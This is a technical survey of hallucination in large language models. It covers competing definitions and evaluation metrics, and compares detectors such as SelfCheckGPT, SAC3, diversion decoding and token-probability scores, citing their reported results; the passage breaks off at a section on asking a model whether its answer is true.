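# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Detection, Reliability and Ethical Evaluation

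## What counts as a hallucination and what a detector does

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It sometimes produces falsehoods that read as fluently and confidently as truths, such as a court case that never took place or a summary that contradicts the original article. Researchers call this hallucination. In computer vision, the word once had a positive sense and described software that added plausible detail to a blurred face. Translation researchers later used it for output that had little to do with the source sentence, and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 it became the usual name for a chatbot's fabrications. Because hallucinated sentences look like any others, readers cannot identify them by style. This is why there is interest in detectors, which are procedures that score how likely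 an answer, or part of one, is to be hallucinated.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

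Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the only possible continuations are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the answer is Canberra every time. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives the wrong city about three times in ten. The temperature setting, T, changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02; at a temperature of 2, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Nucleus sampling removes the less likely tokens before drawing. With a cut-off of 0.80, it keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.80, in this case Canberra and Sydney.

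Nothing in this loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. A probability of 0.70 reflects how well a token fits the context and patterns in the training text, and a popular misconception can fit very well. The randomness is still useful, because someone can ask the model the same question ten times with sampling switched on and see whether the ten answers (each one is a sample) agree. Disagreement suggests that the model has no firm answer. Wrong answers that differ from sample to sample are scattered errors, while the same wrong answer in nearly every sample is a repeated error. If Sydney had had a probability of 0.97 in the example, all or nearly all ten samples would probably have given that answer.

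### Drawing the boundaries

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. Several other failures look similar, and researchers disagree about which of them count as hallucinations.

*HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), does not count stale facts as hallucinations. Its example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games, held in 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues exclude such errors partly for a practical reason. Teaching a model to decline when unsure suppresses invented answers but adds no knowledge, whereas correcting a stale fact requires a newer source.

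Unlike an unqualified claim, an admitted guess such as "I am not sure, but perhaps 1912" shows the reader that the answer may be wrong. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) insist that evaluators must treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims. An evaluator can still assess "X is 70% likely", but as a claim about a probability.

Reasoning errors are harder to classify. A model that computes 5+5×5 as 50 (the answer is 30) has every fact it needs but applies the wrong order of operations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists this example as a hallucination, under logical inconsistency, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes logically contradictory output. Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, using the example of an agent, a model that takes actions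 on a web page. They count it as a planning error if the agent reads the page correctly but chooses a poor action, and as a hallucination if it tries to click a "Submit" button that isn't on the page.

A lie, finally, requires that the model somehow represent the truth and state something else to gain an end. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper on spotting errors through the disagreement between samples, sets such cases apart, along with systematic failures of reasoning. The text of a lie and the text of a hallucination can be identical, so this boundary concerns causes that a reader cannot see. (Whether hallucination is itself a form of dishonesty is an ethical question with its own literature.)

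### Truth to what?

Calling a statement "false or unsupported" leaves open what it has to match. Factuality is agreement with the world. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature fails on factuality, since Jon Fosse won it. Faithfulness is agreement with a document the model was given. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the document places the Olympics and answers "Paris", the answer is correct about the world but misreports the document.

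A second distinction predates chatbots and comes from research on summaries and similar tasks. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that claims the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes, and that may be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the reference text.

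The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic when it conflicts with the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, instead uses the terms for causes, with intrinsic causes lying in the model and extrinsic causes in its knowledge. Two papers can therefore both report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" but measure different things.

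Liu and colleagues try to cover the variants with one scheme. An evaluator has to specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), a view (how much of that world the model had access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as hallucinated if any claim is false. In their opening example, a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and when asked for his address it replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

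The scheme is useful as a checklist, but it does not cover the older definitions as well as Liu and colleagues suggest. An extrinsic addition, such as the 1797 manuscript, is classed as "unknown" and so is not counted as a hallucination, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the source is complete and that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude errors of incentive, where a model has signs of being unsure but its training rewarded confident answers. Their formal condition cannot exclude these errors, because it tests only whether a claim is false, regardless of the cause.

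The definition of hallucination can also determine a result in advance. Cossio recounts a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assumes a function that assigns exactly one correct output to each input, and it counts any other output as a hallucination. It then uses a diagonal argument to construct a function whose output differs from the model's on at least one input at every stage of training. Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the function's output is an answer. The theorem therefore shows that no model can be right about everything, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must assert falsehoods.

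### What researchers have been counting

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The papers used four different kinds of definition: 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 36 (40%) as any factual error, 19 (21%) as output unfaithful to a given text and 4 (4%) as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty, including papers that merely acknowledged the difference. The paper on SelfCheckGPT, a widely known detector that compares repeated answers, is among those that define hallucination as confident error and then use signs of uncertainty to find it.

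Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were each first author on a hallucination paper. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, whether the model expresses it or a method estimates it, but only four said that their own work did so. The sample is small, and the audit leaves out work published under headings such as "factuality" or "truthfulness", but a gap of 23 to 4 is hard to attribute to chance.

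Kim and colleagues use the strict definition, under which a wrong answer is a hallucination only if it is confident. They count an answer as confident if it contains no explicit expression of doubt, since nearly all model output now sounds fluent. The broad definition, which also includes wrong answers that admit doubt, is easier to apply because an evaluator can use an answer key and need not judge tone. But it gives credit to a detector that mostly catches answers beginning "I'm not sure", even though the reader has already been warned about those errors.

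The term "hallucination" is also disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire for users of language models, reports the objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive anything. Many writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. *Confabulation* (2024) gives some of the reasons: the word does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, and it may be less stigmatising for people with mental illness. But it also notes that many authors use the word as a synonym for hallucination.

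Papers define "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word only for questions that the model gets wrong, without admitting doubt, under every rewording and sampling setting they try. Their definition excludes the sotorasib example, since some samples are right, but includes a misconception that the model repeats every time, which the semantic-entropy paper expressly leaves out. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time meets both definitions. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the confabulations are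 answers that people invent to questions they can't answer, and they serve as test data. Calling wrong answers that vary "scattered errors" and those that stay the same "repeated errors" avoids the confusion.

### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector takes an answer, usually with the question that prompted it, and returns a score. A higher score normally means the answer is more likely to be hallucinated. Using the score to trigger an action, such as a warning or a refusal, also requires choosing a threshold.

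Hallucination can be measured over a whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a single token, and the choice changes the result. Liu and colleagues describe a news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of what analysts expected, and its chief executive explains the shortfall. A model summarises this in two sentences: the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and the chief executive praised its strong performance. The answer as a whole is hallucinated, and so is each sentence. But of the three claims that Liu and colleagues extract, the revenue figure is correct, so the hallucination rate by claim is two in three. At the token level, the errors are mainly in the words "exceeded" and "praised". Finer units make errors easier to locate, but a person or program must first split the text into claims and can do it badly.

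Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box detector needs only text. It can collect further samples or send follow-up questions, so anyone who can use a chatbot can run it. A grey-box detector also needs the token probabilities, which some commercial services return in part and others withhold. A white-box detector uses the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to each prediction, and this generally requires a copy of the model. These categories describe only access to the model, so a black-box detector can still depend heavily on outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia used to check answers.

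Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five families by the signal they use: retrieval of outside evidence, uncertainty, embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), learning from labelled examples, and consistency between answers. They doubt that any one family performs well in every situation. Retrieval depends on the quality of its sources, for instance, and uncertainty methods often miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

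### How to read a detector's results

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing yields 50%. For example, suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes twelve pairs. The first hallucinated answer outscores all four correct ones and the other two outscore three each, so the detector orders ten of the twelve pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 83%.

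AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how free the flagged answers are of false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list of answers from the highest score, note the precision at each hallucinated answer, and average these values. In the example they are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which gives 81%. The guessing level equals the share of answers that are hallucinated, here three in seven, or 43%.

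The two measures diverge when hallucinations are rare. Suppose there are ten times as many correct answers, with the same spread of scores. AUROC stays at 83%, because the chance of ordering a random pair correctly has not changed. But ten correct answers now share the score of 0.7 and rank ahead of the second hallucination. The precisions fall to 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and AUC-PR drops to 47%, compared with 7% for random guessing. An AUC-PR figure therefore means little without the base rate, which is the share of answers that were hallucinated. The figure also depends on which class a paper treats as positive, since some papers measure how well a detector finds the correct answers.

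Calibration is a different property, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers is calibrated at that level if eighty are right, and overconfident by twenty points if only sixty are. A common summary measure, expected calibration error, averages these gaps over groups of answers, weighted by group size. If a model gets seventy of a hundred answers right at 90% confidence and sixty of another hundred right at 60% confidence, the gaps are twenty points and zero, so the expected calibration error is ten points.

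A detector can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. A detector that gives every hallucinated answer 0.52 and every correct one 0.51 has an AUROC of 100%, but its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities. If a fifth of the answers are hallucinated, a detector that gives every answer 0.20 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 50%.

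## Comparing repeated answers: SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) detects hallucinations by comparing a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. When a chatbot writes someone's biography twice, the birthplace and career should stay the same if the model learned them in training, but invented details will probably change. The method is black-box, so it does not need token probabilities, which ChatGPT's interface did not return in 2023. It also needs no encyclopedia or labelled examples. Researchers in 2026 still use it as a standard comparison for new detectors.

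A model that puts nearly all its probability on one town of birth will name that town in nearly every sample. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten towns, each will turn up about twice in twenty samples, and about eighteen samples will disagree with the original answer, whichever town it named. Agreement between samples therefore lets someone who cannot see the model's probabilities estimate them roughly. It also indicates truth, provided that the model concentrates its probability on facts it has learned and scatters it when it has learned nothing, which models do not always do.

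### From samples to a score

Manakul and colleagues first generate the answer they want to check, with the temperature set to zero so that the model gives roughly its most likely text. They then send the same prompt twenty more times at a temperature of 1. They compare each sentence of the original answer with each of the twenty samples and average the results into a score for that sentence. The average of the sentence scores is the score for the passage. The samples serve only as a comparison, so nobody checks whether they are accurate.

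The comparison itself is the difficult step, and the paper tries five versions of it.

BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing numerical representations of their words. For each sentence in the answer, the detector finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1. This method can miss factual contradictions because sentences such as "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in Bristol" score as very similar.

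The question-answering version generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original passage and once from a sample, and the score rises with the share of answers that differ. This method tests facts directly, but it requires a chain of four specially trained models, any of which can make a mistake.

The n-gram version pools the samples and the original answer and calculates how often each word occurs in the pool. A sentence gets a high score if it contains a rare word. If "Leeds" appears twice in 1,000 words, its probability is 0.002 and its score, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 6.2. A word that appears twenty times scores 3.9. Manakul and colleagues also tried sequences of several words, but single words (unigrams) worked best. These scores have no upper limit, so *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer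 from low-resource effect?* (2026), which uses the n-gram version as a baseline, averages over the words and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

The NLI version uses an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open (the task is known as natural language inference, or NLI). The classifier produces a raw number for each of the three verdicts. With *c* for contradiction and *e* for support (entailment), the formula for one sample is

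P = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*e*))

and the score for the sentence is the average over the N samples:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

For example, a model writes "She was born in Leeds", and only the third of five samples also names Leeds. If the contradiction probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.85, the score is their average, 0.72.

The prompt version replaces the classifier with a general language model. It shows the model one sample as context, followed by the sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence, yes or no. Each answer becomes a number *x*, which is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and the score is again an average:

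score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

In the Leeds example, four answers of "no" and one of "yes" give 0.8.

The NLI and prompt versions handle omissions differently. Suppose a sentence gives a birthplace and a sample never mentions one. The prompt version should count this as full disagreement, because the sample does not support the sentence. The NLI formula leaves out the "leaves open" probability and divides the contradiction probability by the sum of the other two. If the classifier gives 0.05 to support, 0.15 to contradiction and 0.80 to "leaves open", the formula returns 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, even though the classifier found little conflict. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, keeps all three probabilities in its implementation, so the same sample scores only 0.15. It also uses the highest sentence score as the score for the whole answer, where Manakul and colleagues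 use the average. Two papers can therefore report results for "SelfCheckGPT-NLI" from detectors that score the same answer very differently.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

To test the five versions, Manakul and colleagues picked 238 people from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write a Wikipedia-style passage about each person. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found major inaccuracies in 761, minor ones in 631 and none in 516. Counting both kinds, 73% of the sentences were non-factual.

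To check the labels, two annotators labelled the same 201 sentences. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 with three labels and 0.75 with the two kinds of inaccuracy merged. The distinction between minor and major inaccuracies is therefore fairly uncertain, more so than the distinction between accurate and inaccurate sentences. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

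The table gives AUC-PR in per cent for three tasks: finding non-factual sentences, finding major errors in a harder subset, and finding factual sentences. The last column gives the correlation between each detector's passage scores and the annotators' scores, multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Non-factual | Major errors, harder subset | Factual | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
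| GPT-3's own probabilities (least likely token) | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| LLaMA-30B's probabilities (most uncertain token) | 80.92 | 37.32 | 37.90 | 35.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
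| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The prompt and NLI versions did best at finding non-factual sentences, scoring five to six points above the best result from GPT-3's own token probabilities, even though they are black-box methods with less access to the model. However, 73% of the sentences were non-factual, so even random flags would be right almost three times in four. Someone without GPT-3's probabilities can instead run the text through an open model and use that model's probabilities. The LLaMA row shows the results of this approach, which trailed GPT-3's own probabilities on most measures.

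The other three versions of SelfCheckGPT did not beat GPT-3's token probabilities at finding non-factual sentences. An early version of the paper included only those three, and its results are reported in a review by Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*. Even all three combined scored 87.33, just below the 87.51 from token probabilities, though the combination ranked whole passages better, with a correlation of 69. All five versions worked from the same kind of samples, so SelfCheckGPT's lead in finding non-factual sentences came from a better method of judging agreement.

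The harder subset leaves out 32 passages in which every sentence contained a major inaccuracy. In the remaining 206, the detector has to separate sentences with major inaccuracies from those that are accurate or only slightly wrong. The best token-probability score was 39.01, from LLaMA-30B's average uncertainty over all the tokens in a sentence, and the best from GPT-3's own probabilities was 38.89. The prompt version's 53.19 is clearly better, but averaged over the possible thresholds, only about half of the sentences it flagged would contain a major error. Some of the others would contain a minor error, so not all of them would be false alarms in the ordinary sense. This subset is still the more realistic test, because a reader has little need for a detector to find one bad sentence in a biography that is wrong throughout.

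### Fewer samples, other checkers and a reference text

Manakul and colleagues also tested the method with different numbers of samples. More samples improved the results, but each additional sample helped less. The unigram version needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, as expected of a method that estimates word frequencies. With the prompt version, cutting the samples from twenty to four lowered the passage correlation only from about 78 to 76.

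Later work found even less benefit from extra samples. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested two versions of SelfCheckGPT on the WebQA question set with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing the samples from five to twenty roughly doubled the question-answering version's running time, but its AUC-PR fell from 0.51 to 0.50. The prompt version took about two thirds longer, and its AUC-PR stayed at 0.54. These figures aren't comparable with those for the biographies, because the base rates differ, but they suggest that a user on a tight budget can stop at five samples.

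Another experiment compared two checkers on GPT-3's biographies, using four samples. The passage correlation was about 73 when GPT-3 checked its own text and 76 when ChatGPT did the checking. So a model can check its own text reasonably well, at least if it can follow the question. Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*, repeated the prompt version on the same biographies with a wider range of checkers. For non-factual sentences, the small open model Mistral 7B scored 91.31, Llama 3.1 8B 92.85 and the much larger GPT-4o 94.00. The differences were bigger for factual sentences, where the three models scored 62.76, 70.73 and 74.11. A weaker checker apparently still finds most non-factual sentences but wrongly flags more factual ones.

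The most informative experiment replaced the samples with a real source, the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. With the prompt version, AUC-PR for non-factual sentences barely changed, but on the harder subset it rose from 53 to about 65, and the passage correlation rose from 78 to about 86. The unigram version got worse, presumably because one paragraph contains too few words for useful counts. Samples are thus a good substitute for a source when most of the text is invented, but a noticeably poorer one when truth and error are mixed. However, samples can be generated for any topic, including those without an article.

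### Beyond biographies

All of these results except those on WebQA come from one kind of text, and mostly from one model that is now several generations old. *Chainpoll* (2023), which proposes a rival detector, criticises the dataset because all 238 prompts ask for a Wikipedia page about a specific person. Biographies suit the method unusually well because they are full of dates, places and job titles. A model that has to invent a birth year has many to choose from, so its errors differ from one answer to the next. A yes-or-no question offers only two answers, and a model can give the same wrong one repeatedly.

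Muhammed and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. They had GPT-4o write five solutions to each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and selected one solution per problem for checking. About 86% of these were wrong in whole or in part, so guessing gives an AUC-PR of about 86. The NLI version scored 87.64, barely better than guessing, and its scores had a correlation of 5 with the labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect. This is probably because the entailment model was trained on pairs of everyday sentences and cannot tell whether two lines of algebra conflict. Two correct solutions may also use different methods and share few steps.

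The prompt version did better. With GPT-3.5 as the checker, it reached 95.66 for wrong solutions and 56.95 for correct ones. The second figure is rough because only 137 solutions were correct, but it is far above the score of about 14 expected from guessing.

*SelfCheckAgent* aims to improve on SelfCheckGPT. It keeps the samples but compares them in three new ways: word counts that treat related words as similar, larger language models fine-tuned as entailment models, and checkers that reason step by step before answering. On the biographies, the best of these gained less than a point for non-factual sentences (94.14 against 93.42) and about eight points for factual ones. On the mathematics problems, none beat the original prompt version at finding wrong solutions. Muhammed and colleagues single out GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 94.89, but SelfCheckGPT scored 95.66 in their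 own results. For correct solutions, GPT-4o reached only 30.58, while the older GPT-3.5 with the same kind of prompt reached 57.62. If the model makes the same mistake in all five solutions, even a better comparison will find no disagreement between them.

### Rephrased questions and second models

Other research changes the samples being compared. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for truth. When asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer, so comparing its samples would not have revealed the error. In another case, ChatGPT's answer at a temperature of zero was right, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong, so a detector would have flagged a correct answer.

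Their remedy for consistent errors is to vary the question. When asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", the model said no and claimed that the number was divisible by 7 and 13. It gave the same answer when the question was repeated, although one sample listed the divisors as 7 and 19. The original wording had apparently triggered the error, because when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, the model correctly said yes, contradicting its first answer.

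*SAC3* automates this in three steps. First, a language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The target model then answers each remaining rewording. Finally, a language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair and assigns 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if not, and the score is the average. The comparison includes the questions because opposite answers can be consistent. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other divisors?". An optional extension also puts the original question and the rewordings to a second model and adds its disagreement to the total, with an adjustable weight.

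Zhang and colleagues compared this with a plain self-check that sampled ten answers to the original question. With GPT-3.5 as the target, rewording the question raised AUROC from 65.9% to 99.4% on questions about prime numbers and from 56.1% to 99.7% on questions about US senators. These results are less impressive than they look, because all the questions in each set have the same correct answer. Every number in the first set is prime, and the false answers are all the same prepared sentence, so a rule that flagged every "no" would have scored 100%.

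The open-ended questions are a better guide. Zhang and colleagues took 250 examples from each of two question sets and labelled the answers by hand. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the plain self-check had an AUROC of 74.2%. Rewording the questions raised this to 81.3%, and putting the reworded questions to Guanaco-33b, a smaller open model, raised it to 88.0%. On Natural Questions, which come from real searches, rewording raised the AUROC from 70.5% to 77.2%, but Guanaco alone reached only 72.7%, and adding it to the rewordings brought no gain. A second model helps when it can correctly answer questions that the target cannot. On the senator questions, the second models often declined to answer, which made detection much worse. In a test made up entirely of false answers, checking against Guanaco's answers caught 45.6% of them, compared with 97.0% for rewording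 alone.

Rewording also helped less with a stronger target model. With GPT-4, rewording raised accuracy on the senator questions to 61.6%, from 18.4% for the plain self-check, but this was still well below the result for GPT-3.5. Rewording exposes errors that depend on how a question is worded. An error that the model repeats under every wording will go undetected unless a second model does not share it.

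### Cutting the cost

All of these methods require extra computation. *HalluSAE* (2026), which proposes a white-box detector, estimates that SelfCheckGPT takes five times as much computation as an ordinary answer with five samples and ten times as much with ten, compared with 2.3 times for its own method. These figures cover only text generation. The prompt version also checks each sentence against each sample, so with twenty samples a biography of average length, eight sentences, needs another 160 checks. A service can generate the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

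Rewording does not solve this problem. The full version of *SAC3* makes three times as many model calls as a plain self-check, not counting those that write the rewordings and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains diminished after five rewordings and suggest using two to four, which reduces the number of calls.

Some newer detectors do not need extra answers. *HALT* (2026) takes the token probabilities that the language model computed while writing its answer and feeds them to a small network with 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). SelfCheckGPT's entailment model has about 400 million parameters and can run only after the extra answers have been generated. However, detectors like HALT need access to the token probabilities, so they cannot work from the text alone.

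Diversion decoding falls between the two approaches. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random samples with one deliberate attempt to get a different answer from the model. The model first answers the question by greedy decoding. As it answers again, a program compares the new text with the first answer, rejects any word that would make the two too similar, and tries the next most likely candidate. If every candidate is rejected, the attempt ends.

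A model that is confident in its first answer keeps returning to it, even when that answer is rejected. In the paper's example, the model was asked for the capital of France but barred from writing "Paris", and it tried other ways of writing the same word, including "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". When it was asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it first answered Mississippi but switched to Utah after only two rejections.

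To turn this resistance into a score, Abdeen and colleagues recorded six features, including the number of rejected words and the probabilities the model assigned them. They trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these features, using 1,300 labelled questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and tested it on 3,600 others. Its AUROC was 74.66% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 78.49% with the 13-billion-parameter version. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, reached 71.9% and 72.1%. Diversion decoding typically generated 3.6 times as many tokens as the original answer, while drawing ten samples generates ten times as many.

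The saving is real, but the comparison favours the new method because its classifier was trained on questions from the same set as the test, whereas semantic entropy uses no labelled examples. Abdeen and colleagues did not run SelfCheckGPT, so their results don't show which of the two methods detects more hallucinations. They also used a crude test of correctness, accepting any answer whose wording overlapped enough with the answer key, and they tested only two models from 2023 on one set of short factual questions. The method needs token probabilities and control over each decoding step, so a user of a closed chatbot cannot run it. It also still treats confidence as a sign of truth, even though a confident wrong answer is as hard to change as a right one.

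## Measuring the model's uncertainty: token probabilities and semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers gives an outside estimate of how a model distributes probability across possible answers. Someone with grey-box access can read the token probabilities directly. The simplest scores based on them need almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities when it generates text. However, token probabilities combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

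### Scores from token probabilities

Most of these scores start from the negative logarithm of a token's probability, −log p, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the token becomes less likely. Suppose a model writes "She was born in Leeds" and assigns the five words probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.10 (treating each word as one token). The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.05, 0.22, 0.05 and 2.30, so the average is 0.55 and the maximum is 2.30. Ten more routine words at 0.05 each would lower the average to 0.22, although the birthplace would be as doubtful as before. The maximum would stay at 2.30, but any unlikely word can raise it, including an unusual opening.

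Token entropy measures the spread over all the candidates *v* at one position, whichever of them the model picked:

H = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

If a model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one city had all the probability, the entropy would be 0. Each token in an answer has its own entropy, and detectors usually reduce these to a single number, such as the average. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes keeping the whole distribution of token entropies and comparing it with the distribution in sound answers.

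None of these scores separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". If each sentence has a probability of 0.5, the entropy over sentences is 0.69 nats, even though both sentences name the same capital. Length also affects the scores, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long sentences tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the tokens' log probabilities, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as successful in practice but with little theory behind it.

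### False alarms on names and dates

This confusion causes problems when a detector has to point to the exact words that are wrong. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units such as "March 9, 1941", which they call entities. They labelled 15% of these as hallucinated. They then used 17 open models to calculate token probabilities for the text, and averaged the token scores within each entity.

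The five scores compared were negative log-probability, token entropy, claim-conditioned probability, SAR and Focus. Claim-conditioned probability uses an entailment model to check which of the ten most likely alternatives to a token would change the meaning. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the sentence's meaning. Focus assigns scores only to keywords and adjusts for how common each word is. It also uses the model's attention weights to pass uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, so it needs white-box access.

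The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B from the paper's first version, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). Precision and recall are measured at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | AUC-PR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 57% | 17% | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 57% | 18% | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 57% | 25% | 15% | 100% |
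| SAR | 67% | 27% | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 78% | 40% | 38% | 66% |

The first three scores flag far too many entities. An average biography has 120 entities, of which 18 are hallucinated. At these rates, the negative log-probability would flag about 74 entities, 13 of them correctly. Claim-conditioned probability has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, the same result as flagging every entity. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model, and larger models usually improved the results by less than a percentage point.

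Many false alarms are correct names. One biography correctly lists an actress's films as "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly", but each title had a fairly low probability because the model could have named them in any order. A word's position in the sentence also skews the scores. The models were least confident at the start of a sentence, yet only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six.

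The models supplying the probabilities had not written the biographies, which complicates the design. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better, as GPT-3's did in the SelfCheckGPT experiments, but they would still have been spread over the different orders in which a list of films could be written.

Later detectors have done better on the same data. *Enoki* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when prompted to find the errors, reached an AUROC of 77.6% and an AUC-PR of 36.6%. Focus achieved similar results with a much smaller model. Enoki's own method, which extracts claims from the text and verifies each one, reached 79.7% and 55.1%. The much higher AUC-PR means that far fewer of the flagged entities are false alarms.

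### Asking the model

A different approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt repeats the question, followed by a proposed answer and two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to option A. Because the score depends on a single token, it is less affected by the many ways the answer could be phrased.

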